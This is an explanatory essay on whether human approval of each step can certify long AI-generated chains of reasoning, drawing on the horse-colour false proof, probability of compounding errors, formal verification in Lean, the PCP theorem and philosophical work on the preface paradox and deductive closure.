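# Can human approval of each step certify a long chain of machine reasoning?

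## What approving every step involves

In stepwise approval, people check a long argument by judging one step at a time, and they accept the conclusion if every step passes. The method matters because AI systems now write arguments of hundreds or thousands of steps, often for people who could not have written them and who struggle to keep the whole argument in mind. It is an open question whether such approval justifies relying on the conclusion, and how its reliability changes as the argument grows. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics, where authors write out their steps and people have long disagreed about what it takes to check them.

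A *step* is one claim in an argument, together with the reason given for it from earlier claims. A *chain* is an ordered set of steps leading to a conclusion. It may branch into cases, and one early claim may support several later ones. To *certify* a conclusion is to entitle someone who has not checked the argument to rely on the conclusion at a stated level of confidence. For example, an engineer who uses a theorem without reading its proof needs such a certificate. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), a design for verifying AI-written reasoning, calls this goal "justified reliance" and distinguishes it from making a system right more often. Someone using a model that is right nine times in ten still doesn't know which answers are wrong.

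### The procedure

The model writes a chain of reasoning, and a person or another program divides it into steps. One or more people judge each step, and the chain passes only if they approve every step.

Approving every step requires deciding how large a step is, since a page of algebra can count as one step or as forty. If steps are large, each approval covers several inferences. Smaller steps require more approvals and make it harder for the reader to see where the argument is going. One person may read everything, or different people may read different parts. If several people judge the same step, they also need a rule for disagreement, such as whether one objection is enough to reject a step that five others approved.

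Judging a step is less simple than it sounds, because a reader can ask whether the new claim is true, whether it follows somehow from what came before, or whether the reason given supports it. Saldivar and Slivinski settle on the last of these and make it exact. Let S<sub>i−1</sub> be the list of what the argument has established before step i, and S<sub>i</sub> the list afterwards. Write Δ(S<sub>i−1</sub>, S<sub>i</sub>) for everything that changed between the two, and L(e<sub>i</sub>) for the changes that the stated reason e<sub>i</sub> permits, given the problem and the earlier claims. The step is acceptable only if

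Δ(S<sub>i−1</sub>, S<sub>i</sub>) ⊆ L(e<sub>i</sub>),

and only if every premise the reason depends on is already on the list. Going from 2x + 3 = 7 to x = 2 passes. Dividing both sides of an equation by a quantity that nobody has shown to be nonzero does not, even if the result happens to be correct. The judges in their system are language models, but one could put the same question to a person.

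The rule that every step must pass comes from logic. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition of proof that he credits to David Hilbert: a sequence of formal statements A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>n</sub> in which each A<sub>i</sub> either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, A<sub>j</sub> and "A<sub>j</sub> implies A<sub>i</sub>". If every entry meets that condition, the last entry is proved, and the sequence as a whole needs no further check. This guarantee depends on every step being valid, and a person's approval is only evidence that a step is valid.

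A *formal proof* is written in a logical language in which a program can check every inference. Hales (2026) remarks in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory check one by hand, but the number of steps usually makes it a job for software. Mathematicians mostly write *informal proofs*, in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers that leaves out routine details. These omissions keep the text readable, but they also allow *gaps*, places where the argument moves on without stating a reason and the reader cannot reconstruct one. A line that an expert fills in within seconds may be a gap for a student, and sometimes even the author cannot fill it.

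That happened to Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who wrote a long manuscript on magic squares, grids of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum. He believed he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different positive square numbers. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that a journal's reviewer thought the argument probably contained a mistake, declined to look for it, and advised him to write the argument as a formal proof. Near the end of that work, he had to state separately a claim his manuscript had passed over. He then saw that he had no proof of it, and that the whole argument depended on it.

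### A short chain with one bad step

A well-known false proof shows the same problem on a small scale. It is supposed to show that in any group of n horses, all have the same colour. George Pólya set a version of it as an exercise in 1954, and Joel Cohen introduced the version with horses in a satirical article in 1961. The proof uses mathematical induction, which proves a statement for the number 1, shows that whenever the statement holds for some number n it also holds for n + 1, and concludes that it holds for every whole number from 1 up.

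1. In any group of one horse, all the horses have the same colour. *Reason:* there is only one horse.
2. Suppose that for some n, at least 1, all the horses in any group of n have the same colour. *Reason:* induction allows this assumption.
3. Stand any n + 1 horses in a row and lead the last one away. The n horses that remain share a colour. *Reason:* step 2.
4. Bring the last horse back and lead the first one away. The n horses that remain share a colour. *Reason:* step 2.
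5. The first horse and the last horse have the same colour. *Reason:* by steps 3 and 4, both match the horses in the middle of the row.
6. All n + 1 horses have the same colour. *Reason:* steps 3 and 5.
7. The claim holds for every n. *Reason:* step 1 covers one horse, and steps 2 to 6 lead from any n to n + 1.
8. All the horses in the world have the same colour. *Reason:* step 7, with n as the number of horses there are.

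If eight people each checked one of these steps, every one of them would have a decent reason to approve it. Step 1 is trivial, and step 2 is only a supposition. Steps 3 and 4 apply that supposition to groups of the right size, step 6 combines the earlier results, step 7 is a textbook use of induction, and step 8 is a special case of step 7. The person checking step 5 will probably picture a row of five or six horses, see that the ones in the middle belong to both groups, and approve the step.

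That person is right about five or six horses. The step also holds for three, because there is still a horse in the middle. But when n = 1, the row has only two horses, A and B. Removing B leaves only A, which has the same colour as itself, and removing A leaves only B, so steps 3 and 4 are true. Step 5 fails because there is no horse in the middle to connect A's colour to B's. This is the only value of n for which it fails, but it breaks the induction because the argument can't get from one horse to two.

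Step 5 has what Saldivar and Slivinski call a hidden premise, something the inference needs that is neither on the list of earlier claims nor part of the reason given. The premise is that n is at least 2. Adding it to step 2 makes step 5 sound, and steps 2 to 6 then correctly show that if any two horses share a colour, all horses do. The proof still fails, but now at step 7, which needs a starting case of two horses when step 1 covers only one.

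### Four questions

People who say that they have checked every step may be answering any of four questions, and the horses help to pull them apart.

One question is whether each step is valid. That depends on logic, not on readers' opinions. Step 5 was invalid before anyone looked at it, and approving it would not make it valid.

Whether a person would notice an invalid step is a question about people, and also about how the author has written the chain. Saldivar and Slivinski split the probability of missing an error accordingly:

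P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it | exposed).

A reader checking each step can miss an error because the text does not show it or because the reader overlooks it. One study planted errors in 95 proofs and compared language-model judges that examined explicit changes, one step at a time, with judges that read each proof whole. The step-by-step judges caught 90.6% of the hidden premises and the whole-proof judges caught 62.5%. The two groups did equally well on arithmetic errors. The result gives no rate for human readers, but it does suggest that the layout of a chain affects which errors are caught. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) observes that human authors tend to leave traces where they found the work hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that these help a reader see where to slow down. He worries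 that polished AI text can lack these traces, so that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

Even if every step is approved, the conclusion may not be justified. Suppose the reader of step 5 assumes that the row has a middle, and approves the step. The reader of step 7 assumes that step 5 covers every n from 1 up, and approves too. Both approvals are reasonable, but the readers have approved different arguments, and no one was asked to compare their assumptions. Even a single careful reader of all eight steps has eight separate reasons for confidence, and it takes a further argument to turn these into a reason to believe the conclusion, let alone one that other people can rely on.

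The last question is whether the statement proved means what the reader thinks it means. The repaired steps 2 to 6 are a correct proof of a conditional statement about horses, but someone who hears only that experts have verified "the horse theorem" will believe something else. Saldivar and Slivinski call such mistakes errors of interpretation, as opposed to errors of derivation, and correct inference afterwards does not fix them. One example is misreading "at most" in the problem as "at least" in the first line. Another is a term whose meaning drifts over many steps with no visible change at any one of them.

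### Two other ways to check

*Formal verification* has a computer check the inferences. A *proof assistant* is software for writing and checking formal proofs, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular one among mathematicians. Lean's *kernel* is the small part that decides whether a formal proof is valid. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's developers also recommend running a proof through several checkers written by other programmers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the rest. In a formal version of the horse proof, step 5 would require the author to produce a horse belonging to both groups, and there is none when n = 1. People must still judge whether the *specification*, the formal statement and definitions that the proof is supposed to establish, matches the intended theorem. In a count by the mathematician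 Kevin Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), around 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

An *outcome check* tests only the final answer and ignores the reasoning. If a model reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check by multiplying. Finding a black horse and a white one refutes the horse theorem, even if nobody has examined step 5. Such a check can be quick and decisive, but many conclusions can't be tested this way. For example, checking individual cases can't prove a theorem about all whole numbers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts short-answer mathematics with research problems that call for a complete argument, whose correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

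### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In an essay dated August 2026, Tao asks what would follow if AI tools could soon do a reasonable fraction of research mathematics. One consequence, he argues, is that proofs would pile up faster than anyone could verify them, a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". He cites a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. A substantial number of these had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and several of the people who submitted them had said they were not qualified to do so.

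Less than two months later, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. An average result took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, by Buzzard's count in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For the others, a reader who wants to know whether the proof is right has to read it or find someone who will. Volunteers usually do this work, and *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a paper on AI-guided proofs, warns that a supply of easily produced, plausible proofs will add to the load on an already strained refereeing system.

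The length of a chain can also make it impractical for a person to approve every step. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines. A person who read one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities used Lean's kernel to check it within about a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But in legal analysis or medical decision support, two of the uses that Saldivar and Slivinski have in mind, it is often unclear what formal statement a kernel should check, and the outcome may be known only after someone has acted on the advice.

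## Probability: how small errors add up over many steps

### Hume on long demonstrations

Philosophers have long recognized that an argument can be less certain than any of its steps. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume granted that the rules of mathematics are infallible but argued that the people who apply them are fallible. He concluded that someone who finishes a proof should consider how often their reasoning has gone wrong before, and treat the result as probable rather than certain. The probability is lower for people who often make mistakes and for complicated questions.

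Hume's example was a clerk adding a long column of figures. Nobody thinks the total is certain. But even the longest sum is a series of additions of two numbers, and if each of those were certain, the total would be too. Hume concluded that even the smallest addition carries some chance of error. If he is right, making steps smaller cannot make a person's approval of them infallible.

Hume also described what raises confidence. A mathematician becomes more confident each time he goes over his proof, more so when his friends approve of it, and most of all when the learned world accepts it. Merchants get extra security from the "artificial structure" of their accounts, presumably double-entry bookkeeping, where a slip in one place makes two totals disagree. More readers and better structure are still the main remedies for errors that add up over many steps.

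The section then makes a much more drastic claim, which *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise*, a scholarly reading of it, distinguishes from the first. My estimate of my own reliability is also fallible, so it needs a correction, which needs another, and so on endlessly. Hume thought that logic would then require "a total extinction of belief", although he added that nobody has ever sincerely held such a view. The conclusion doesn't follow, because he wrongly assumed that no finite quantity can survive infinitely many reductions. If the first doubt removes 1% of my confidence and each later doubt removes half as much as the one before, at least 98% remains. Thinking about my record may also raise my estimate. The more modest claim about long demonstrations requires only a long chain and a small chance of error at each step, not an infinite series.

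### From one approved step to five hundred

Three rates are enough to put numbers on it. Let e be the share of steps that the model gets wrong, m the miss rate (the probability that a reader approves a wrong step), and f the probability that the reader rejects a good one. A step that is wrong and approved then turns up with probability em, and a step that is right and approved with probability (1 − e)(1 − f). Every approved step is one or the other, so the *residual error*, the probability that an approved step is wrong, is

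r = em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 steps wrong, an error rate of 2%, and a reader misses 30% of the wrong steps but never rejects a good one. The reader approves six wrong steps along with the 980 good ones, so r, the share of approved steps that are wrong, is 6/986, or about 0.6%. These rates are only illustrative, and human miss rates depend heavily on the task and the reader.

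If errors and misses at different steps are independent, an approved chain of n steps is free of errors with probability (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. With r at 0.6%, that is about 74% for 50 steps and 5% for 500. Without a reader, the 500-step chain would have only a 0.004% chance of being error-free, so the reader improves the odds more than a thousandfold. The approved chain still has about a 95% chance of containing an error, even though each step taken alone deserves more than 99% confidence. This puzzle is related to the preface paradox in philosophy. With a much lower error rate, the same problem appears in longer chains. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* that at one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to have failed.

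A 95% probability of success over 500 steps requires r to be near 0.01%. If the model still errs on 2% of steps, the reader can miss only about one wrong step in 200. With the original reader, the model can make only one error in about 2,900 steps.

Raising f from zero to 10% only raises r from 0.61% to 0.68%. But f matters a great deal if every step must pass. A reader who wrongly rejects 1% of good steps will approve every step of a flawless 500-step chain less than one time in a hundred, and extra readers lower that chance further if each has a veto. In practice someone has to overrule objections, and each time they may approve a real error.

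Reviewers can also easily undercount n. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems*, imagines a system in which every published theorem comes with a formal proof of at most 1,000 steps, where citing an earlier theorem counts as one step. Replacing each citation with its proof, and doing the same for the citations in that proof, can produce a far longer proof. A citation may take up one line of a model's argument, but its chance of being wrong depends on all the proofs it relies on. Ten cited results, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, lower the chain's reliability by about a tenth.

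A flawed chain can still have a true conclusion. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, describes several flawed proofs that mathematicians later corrected. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that calls its own evidence anecdotal, reports that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than proofs of false ones. So the 5% above is the probability that the argument is sound as written, and the theorem may be much more likely to be true. But mathematicians often have good reasons to expect a theorem to be true before anyone proves it, and someone who believes a conclusion only because a model's chain leads there has no such reasons.

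### When errors are not independent

Real errors are rarely independent, since a model that misunderstands a definition early on will probably misuse it later. Even without independence, if each of the n steps in an approved chain has a probability of at most r of being wrong, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most nr. For 500 steps and an r of 0.01%, this bound is 5%, almost the same as the probability if errors were independent. With an r of 0.6%, the bound is 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

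When errors cluster in certain chains, more of the other chains are free of them. Suppose that half of all approved chains cover easy problems and have a residual error of 0.1% per step, while the other half cover hard problems and have 1.1%. The average is still 0.6%. At 500 steps, about 61% of the easy chains are sound and almost none of the hard ones are. Overall, roughly 30% are sound, compared with 5% if every chain had the average error rate, but this helps only someone who can tell which kind of chain they have.

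Dependence between readers does harm. If a second reader has the same miss rate and misses errors independently of the first, only 9% of wrong steps get past both, and the 500-step chain is sound with probability of about 40%. In general, two readers both miss a wrong step with probability

m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is 1, the second reader adds nothing.

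Saldivar and Slivinski's split between errors that the text exposes and errors that it doesn't suggests where such correlation comes from. If the text hides an error, it hides it from everyone. Readers can also share a habit of thought, as when everyone who checks the horse proof pictures a row of five or six horses. Suppose one wrong step in ten is invisible to all readers for reasons like these, and readers miss the others independently, at a rate that keeps each person's overall miss rate at 30%. The probability that an approved 500-step chain is sound then looks like this:

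| Readers per step | Fully independent misses | One error in ten invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 23% |
| 3 | 76% | 33% |
| 5 | 98% | 36% |

After five readers the last column barely changes, and it never exceeds 36% however many readers are added. Two fully independent readers do better than a thousand who share the blind spot. Hume's mathematician was right to be more confident after the learned world applauded his proof, but how much more depends on whether its members had examined the proof in different ways.

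### Smaller steps

Dividing a chain into smaller steps lowers the residual error of each step but raises the number of steps, and these two effects can cancel out. Suppose an author rewrites 500 steps as 5,000 without adding or removing errors, so e falls from 2% to 0.2%. If readers still miss 30% of wrong steps, the chain has a 5% probability of being sound, as before.

Small steps help only if they make errors easier to see. If the miss rate drops to 10%, the figure rises to 37%. Saldivar and Slivinski's results with language-model judges suggest that this is possible, at least for hidden premises. But the rewriting adds thousands of new claims, some of which may be wrong. If e falls only to 0.4%, the 37% drops to 13%. These calculations also assume that a reader is as alert at the five-thousandth approval as at the first.

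### Reading only some of the steps

Checking a random sample of steps saves effort, but it is a poor way to find a single error. If a reader picks k of the n steps at random, the probability of leaving out the one wrong step is 1 − k/n. With 50 steps out of 500, that is 90%. If the reader also overlooks 30% of the errors in the steps they check, the chance of catching the error is 7%.

Sampling works better against a chain with many errors. An unchecked 500-step chain from the model above contains ten errors on average, and a random sample of 50 steps would include at least one of them about two times in three. Sampling can therefore show that a chain is error-prone, and it can help someone estimate a model's error rate over many chains. But a clean sample doesn't rule out many errors. If the chain had 27 wrong steps, the sample would include none of them about one time in twenty, so even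 a reader who never overlooks anything would find no errors.

Computer scientists have found a way around this for formal proofs. In 1991, László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed that a computer can rewrite a formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a tiny part of it. The PCP (*probabilistically checkable proof*) theorem, proved in 1992, reduced the number of bits the checker reads to a constant, however long the proof. A correct proof, properly rewritten, always passes. If the statement has no proof of the permitted length, any text submitted as a proof fails the check with probability at least one half. Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting such a text to less than one in a million.

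A proof can be rewritten so that any error spreads over the whole text. Suppose the proof is written as a list of 500 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree 499 or less takes those values at the points 1 to 500, and a computer can replace the list with the polynomial's values at a million points. To keep the numbers small, it works with remainders after division by a prime slightly above a million. Changing one number in the list gives a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 499 points. Comparing the million-value texts for the original and altered lists at one random position will therefore reveal a difference with probability above 99.9%, whereas comparing the two lists themselves at one random position would reveal it one time in 500. The full construction needs further checks to test whether the text consists of values of such a polynomial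 and whether the steps it encodes follow the rules of inference.

Nothing similar exists for ordinary prose. The rewriting starts from a formal proof, and a person can't interpret the values that the checker reads. One bad inference hidden in 500 paragraphs of English stays in a single paragraph.

### Replies from mathematical practice

Mathematicians trust long proofs, generally with good results. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) calculates that if a judge has a 1% chance of error at each step, the probability of assessing a proof correctly is about 37% for 100 steps and under 2% for 400. Since people can clearly assess at least some proofs reliably, he infers that they must be doing something other than checking a long series of inferences one by one.

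Viteri and DeDeo model a proof as a network in which each claim is a point, linked to every earlier claim it relies on. The first version of their paper, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, uses 48 proofs from the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) and four human-written texts: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A later revision drops Spinoza and adds an algebra textbook and a recent research paper.

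A simulated reader begins with a mild inclination to believe each claim, then goes back over the network, on average ten times per claim, and tends to bring each claim into line with the majority of its neighbours. These neighbours include the claims that it rests on and also the claims that follow from it. The second kind of influence is *abduction*, in which a believable consequence lends support to its premises. A parameter β sets how strongly neighbours pull on one another, and it corresponds to an error rate per link of

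ε = 1 / (1 + e<sup>2β</sup>),

where the e on the right is the mathematical constant 2.718… and not the model's error rate.

Along any one path, influence fades exponentially with distance. But in a densely connected network, the number of paths between two claims can also grow exponentially. When this growth offsets the fading, at an error rate of roughly 10%, belief jumps from doubt to near certainty across the whole proof. At an error rate of 1%, belief in the final theorem ended above 99% for most of the Coq proofs, at 94% for Wiles's proof and at 91% for Spinoza.

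These percentages describe what the simulated reader believes, and Viteri and DeDeo say that such belief can be strong and false. In their model, accepting one of two premises already makes the conclusion more credible, although logic requires both. A claim that many later steps reuse also becomes a source of confidence, even though an error in it would invalidate all of those steps. Viteri and DeDeo note that a proof with a logical error could still convince people if it led to many reasonable-looking consequences. Testing whether flawed proofs behave differently would require a collection of them, and the study's data contain only accepted proofs and texts.

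Abduction can also expose an error. Readers of the horse proof look for the bad step because they know that horses come in different colours. If the conclusion were an unfamiliar inequality, nothing about it would prompt them to recheck step 5.

Multiple paths improve actual reliability when each is enough on its own to establish the claim. Viteri and DeDeo compare a single argument of 2k steps, which fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>2k</sup>, with two independent arguments of k steps for the same claim, which both fail with probability (1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>)². With the residual error of 0.6% and k = 50, the single argument of 100 steps fails about 46% of the time, while both shorter arguments fail only about 7% of the time.

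Avigad's answer is that mathematicians write proofs in ways that make them robust. They divide a proof into lemmas, so that a reader can test each part separately and an author can often repair one part without changing the rest. They use analogies with familiar proofs, which lets readers concentrate on the differences. They like to state lemmas in their most general form, which makes false ones easier to refute. They also collect examples. If an argument about groups (sets with a multiplication-like operation) uses the rule (ab)<sup>n</sup> = a<sup>n</sup>b<sup>n</sup>, an experienced reader thinks of groups in which ab and ba differ, and a group with six elements is enough to refute the rule. Finally, they look for several routes to the same result. Three independent routes that each have a 25% chance of failing will all fail less than 2% of the time.

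Avigad wants to defend what philosophers call the standard view, that an informal proof is correct if and only if a formal proof corresponds to it. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, admires the list of practices but argues that it doesn't especially support this view. The practices help an informal proof work as an informal proof, and someone who rejects the standard view could adopt all of them. Several require readers to understand what the argument is about, not just follow rules for symbols. Larvor also observes that most of the list would be good advice for a lawyer or a historian. If so, the list can't fully explain why mathematics is so much more reliable than law or history, and giving AI-written legal analysis the outward form of a mathematical proof may not make it as trustworthy as one.

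### What a model's chain has to offer

In the simplest chain, each step rests only on the one before it, so there is a single path to the conclusion. In Viteri and DeDeo's model, the jump in belief they describe can't happen in linear networks like this one, or in simple branching trees. They expect the most serious errors at bottlenecks, claims that connect one dense cluster to another. That would help a reader decide where to read most carefully, but in a linear chain every step is a bottleneck, and (1 − r)<sup>n</sup> applies in full. Most real chains reuse earlier claims, but this gives the conclusion a second path only if some of the reused claims could be dropped.

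A model can supply part of what is missing if people ask it to state its lemmas separately, work out examples that a reader can test by hand, and point out which earlier claims the argument depends on most. The rest has to come from readers who know the subject and can see enough of the argument to use that knowledge. A person who sees only step 312 and the reason given for it may not notice that a special case from another chapter refutes the lemma. Scott Aaronson, whom Viteri and DeDeo quote, thinks that mathematicians' certainty comes from a new vantage point that the steps helped them reach, and that they could afterwards change or discard individual steps. Approving isolated steps does not bring a reader to that vantage point.

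A second derivation by a different route would change the probabilities more than anything else on Avigad's list. But if the same model writes both derivations, it may make the same mistake twice, just as two readers may miss the same error. In the example with two 50-step arguments, the chance that both fail rises from 7% to about 15% if half of each argument's failures have a cause common to both.

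## Philosophy: from approved steps to a justified conclusion

The calculations so far estimate how often an approved chain contains an error. Philosophers have also asked what a person who approves every step may reasonably believe about the conclusion. Some argue that this person may reasonably believe less than one would expect, even when every step is correct.

### The preface paradox

People who write academic books usually thank their colleagues and take responsibility for any remaining mistakes. Some also admit that there are mistakes. In a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, R. L. Wilder thanked his advisers and added that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein are not their fault". In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) takes such remarks as sincere and shows that they lead to a puzzle.

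Suppose an author makes the claims s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub> in a book. She has thought about each one and believes it. But readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes that at least one claim in this book is false, or in symbols ¬(s<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ s<sub>n</sub>). She can see that her n + 1 beliefs cannot all be true. Yet she has good reason for each of them, and it would be rash to call the book flawless.

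A reviewer who approves every step of a long chain is in the author's position. She can sincerely approve all 500 steps and still believe, from her track record, that at least one approval is a mistake. If we follow a rule of accepting the conclusion once every step has passed, we therefore make an inference that the reviewer herself would refuse to make.

Makinson tentatively suggests that each belief can be rational even if the set of them is not. He admits that this is "perhaps unwelcome", because the author must then change some of her beliefs even though none is at fault on its own. In *Putting Logic in its Place*, David Christensen denies that consistency among all-or-nothing beliefs is a rational ideal, and argues that logic instead constrains how confident people should be. On this view, the author of a long book can rationally be 99.9% confident of each claim and almost certain that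 the book contains an error.

If Christensen is right, a tick beside each step records too little. A reader who is 99% confident of each of 500 steps and a reader who is 99.99% confident of each would both tick every step, but only the second has much reason to trust the whole chain.

### One premise and thousands of steps

In the preface paradox, the risk comes from the number of separate claims. A deduction from a single claim seems safer. If P entails Q, then Q is at least as probable as P, so a chain that starts from one near-certain premise should end in a near-certain conclusion. The corresponding principle about belief is that someone who justifiably believes one claim and competently deduces another from it justifiably believes the second claim too. Philosophers call this *single-premise closure*.

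Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, argues that this principle is false. He imagines a thinker who deduces a second claim from the first, a third from the second, and so on through a very long chain. Each deduction is simple and correct, and she has no other evidence for any of the claims she deduces. But she knows that people make mistakes, and that even a tiny risk of error at each step adds up over thousands of steps. She should think she has probably made a mistake somewhere, and Schechter concludes that it would be irresponsible of her to believe the final claim.

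If every deduction fully preserved her justification, she would be as justified at the end as at the start. She isn't, so at least one short, simple and correct deduction must fail to preserve it fully. Schechter argues that the confidence she is entitled to drops very slightly with each step. The risk of error comes from deducing itself, so it remains even if the premise is certain.

Schechter accepts an exception to closure for cases in which the thinker has a special reason for distrust, as when twenty leading logicians tell her that one of her rules is invalid. But he argues that this exception doesn't save closure, because in the long chain she has a reason to distrust the whole without having a reason to distrust any particular step.

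He lists four mistakes she might have made: using an unreliable rule, using a rule without justification, misapplying a good rule, or joining short deductions incorrectly. In ordinary situations he worries most about misapplied rules and bad joins, because those risks grow with the length of the deduction. Stepwise approval checks for misapplied rules, but a person who sees one step at a time is poorly placed to notice a bad join.

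### Three objections

Schechter considers the objection that self-doubt may undermine only the thinker's belief *that she is justified*, and leave her justification for the conclusion intact. The idea comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who says that in preface cases a person can know the conclusion without knowing that she knows it. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), Williamson accepts that people can in extreme cases know truths that are objectively improbable.

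Schechter answers with an example from Adam Elga. A pilot calculates which way to turn. The plane is so high that she is probably suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning and that people with a mild case can't detect in themselves. In fact she is fine, and her calculation is correct. It would still be irresponsible to turn the plane without checking again, and Schechter takes this to show that the pilot isn't justified in believing the result. Saying that she is justified but has an excuse for checking doesn't explain why it would be wrong not to check, since an excuse would only make checking acceptable.

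A pilot who really had hypoxia could feel just as sure of her answer as one who didn't, and air traffic control could not tell them apart. This matters more for certification than the dispute about levels, because people can't rely on someone else's knowledge if nobody can tell that it is knowledge.

Another objection builds on David Lewis's remarks about methods that recommend themselves. Suppose *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that rates products, also rated magazines and ranked a rival above itself. It would then be advising readers both to trust its ratings and not to. Similarly, it seems incoherent to use a basic rule of reasoning to conclude that one ought to use a different one. If so, nobody can rationally doubt their own basic rules.

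Schechter suspects that this argument fails because it has strange results. A woman watching a video of someone making repeated mistakes could conclude that the person reasons by a bad rule, but she would have to withdraw that conclusion if she discovered that the person was herself. Even if the argument succeeds, it only rules out doubt about the rules themselves. Someone with complete faith in a rule can still misapply it through fever or inattention, and the possibility of such mistakes is enough to raise the problem with long deductions.

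The last objection is that if people must allow for error in every rule they use, they must also allow for error in the rule for doing so, which leaves no rule they can simply follow. Schechter replies that people should police their reasoning as far as is reasonable given their resources, and then stop. He sees no reason to exempt deduction, since people can misapply a deductive rule like any other. He adds that thinkers with greater resources have greater responsibilities, and that too much policing may introduce more errors than it corrects. If the same goes for institutions, a company that relies on a model's chain of reasoning should check it more thoroughly than a lone volunteer should.

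Schechter also explains why closure seems so obvious. People usually associate deduction with short arguments, where the loss is too small to notice, or with published proofs, which mathematicians have tested against examples and their own intuitions. A new chain of 3,000 steps is not short and has not been tested in this way.

### Knowledge and luck

Lasonen-Aarnio (2008) makes a related argument about knowledge in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*. She starts from the premise that a belief isn't knowledge if it is true only by luck. For example, someone who believes out of wishful thinking that she has won a lottery doesn't know it, even if she has won.

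In her main example, a woman believes that she will be about 175.9 cm tall in a week, and deduces that her height will then be between 175 and 176 cm. There is a 10% chance that a hormone she has taken will make her grow by at least a centimetre before then, and an independent 10% chance that she will pick the wrong interval in her deduction. Neither happens. Suppose that knowledge requires avoiding error in at least 90% of similar situations. Her premise and her deduction each meet that standard, but both go right in only 81% of those situations. She therefore doesn't know the conclusion, even though she knows the premise and competently deduces the conclusion from it.

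Starting from a mathematical truth removes the risk of a false premise, but not the risk of a mistake in deduction. Lasonen-Aarnio imagines a thinker who starts this way and has a very slight chance of going wrong at each step. Over enough steps, she would probably end up believing something false. If she gets every step right against the odds, her true belief seems too lucky to count as knowledge.

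*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* replies with the case of Beth, an excellent logician. While she slept, a rival had a chip put in Beth's brain that has a 90% chance of making any deduction she begins go wrong. One morning the chip fails to activate, and Beth correctly deduces Q from a claim P that she knows. Intuitively, she now knows Q. She was lucky to reason well, but given that she did, it was no accident that Q was true. Similarly, an employee who happens to overhear his boss say that he will be fired is lucky to find out, but he does know. Smith (2013) also argues in *Two notions of epistemic risk* that the risk that builds up over single-premise deductions differs in kind from the risk that comes with many premises.

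Even if Beth knows Q, a colleague who has heard about the chip but doesn't know whether it activated shouldn't rely on her result. People who use approved chains are in the colleague's position. They may know roughly how often the model and its readers make mistakes, but they don't know whether either did this time.

*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* argues against Schechter using the example of Sue, who deduces B from A, waits ten years, deduces C from B, and so on for seventy years. By the end she has little justification for her conclusion. But she lost the rest between deductions, as her memory faded, and each deduction may have passed on all the justification she had left. If she makes one deduction per second, the losses are tiny, but they add up over enough steps.

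This doesn't change the practical conclusion. Both sides accept that someone at the end of a very long deduction may have too little justification to believe the result, but they disagree about what caused the loss. If the cause is memory, writing helps, because a reader can look up step 40 instead of remembering it. But a tick beside step 40 shows only that someone once approved it, so the reader has to work through the step again to recover the reasons.

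### Taking in a whole proof

René Descartes identified memory as the weak point of long deductions in his unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, from the 1620s. In Rule VII, he tells readers to run through a chain of reasoning repeatedly, in one continuous movement of thought, until they can pass from the first link to the last so quickly that they barely rely on memory and seem to see the whole at once. He also warns that missing even the smallest link destroys the certainty of the conclusion. In Rule XI, he adds that the exercise enlarges the mind's capacity. Several people can't share this exercise, because the benefit comes from one mind passing over every link.

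John Locke, whom Schechter quotes, was less hopeful about long demonstrations. He compared them to a face reflected from one mirror to another, which loses a little clarity with each reflection until it has "a great mixture of dimness".

Ludwig Wittgenstein set a different requirement in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, that a proof must be "perspicuous" (quoted in Secco and Pereira, *Proofs Versus Experiments*, 2017). He meant that people can easily reproduce the proof and decide with certainty whether a copy is the same proof. Differences in handwriting or colour don't matter as long as the copy keeps what is essential. Philosophers now usually call this property *surveyability*.

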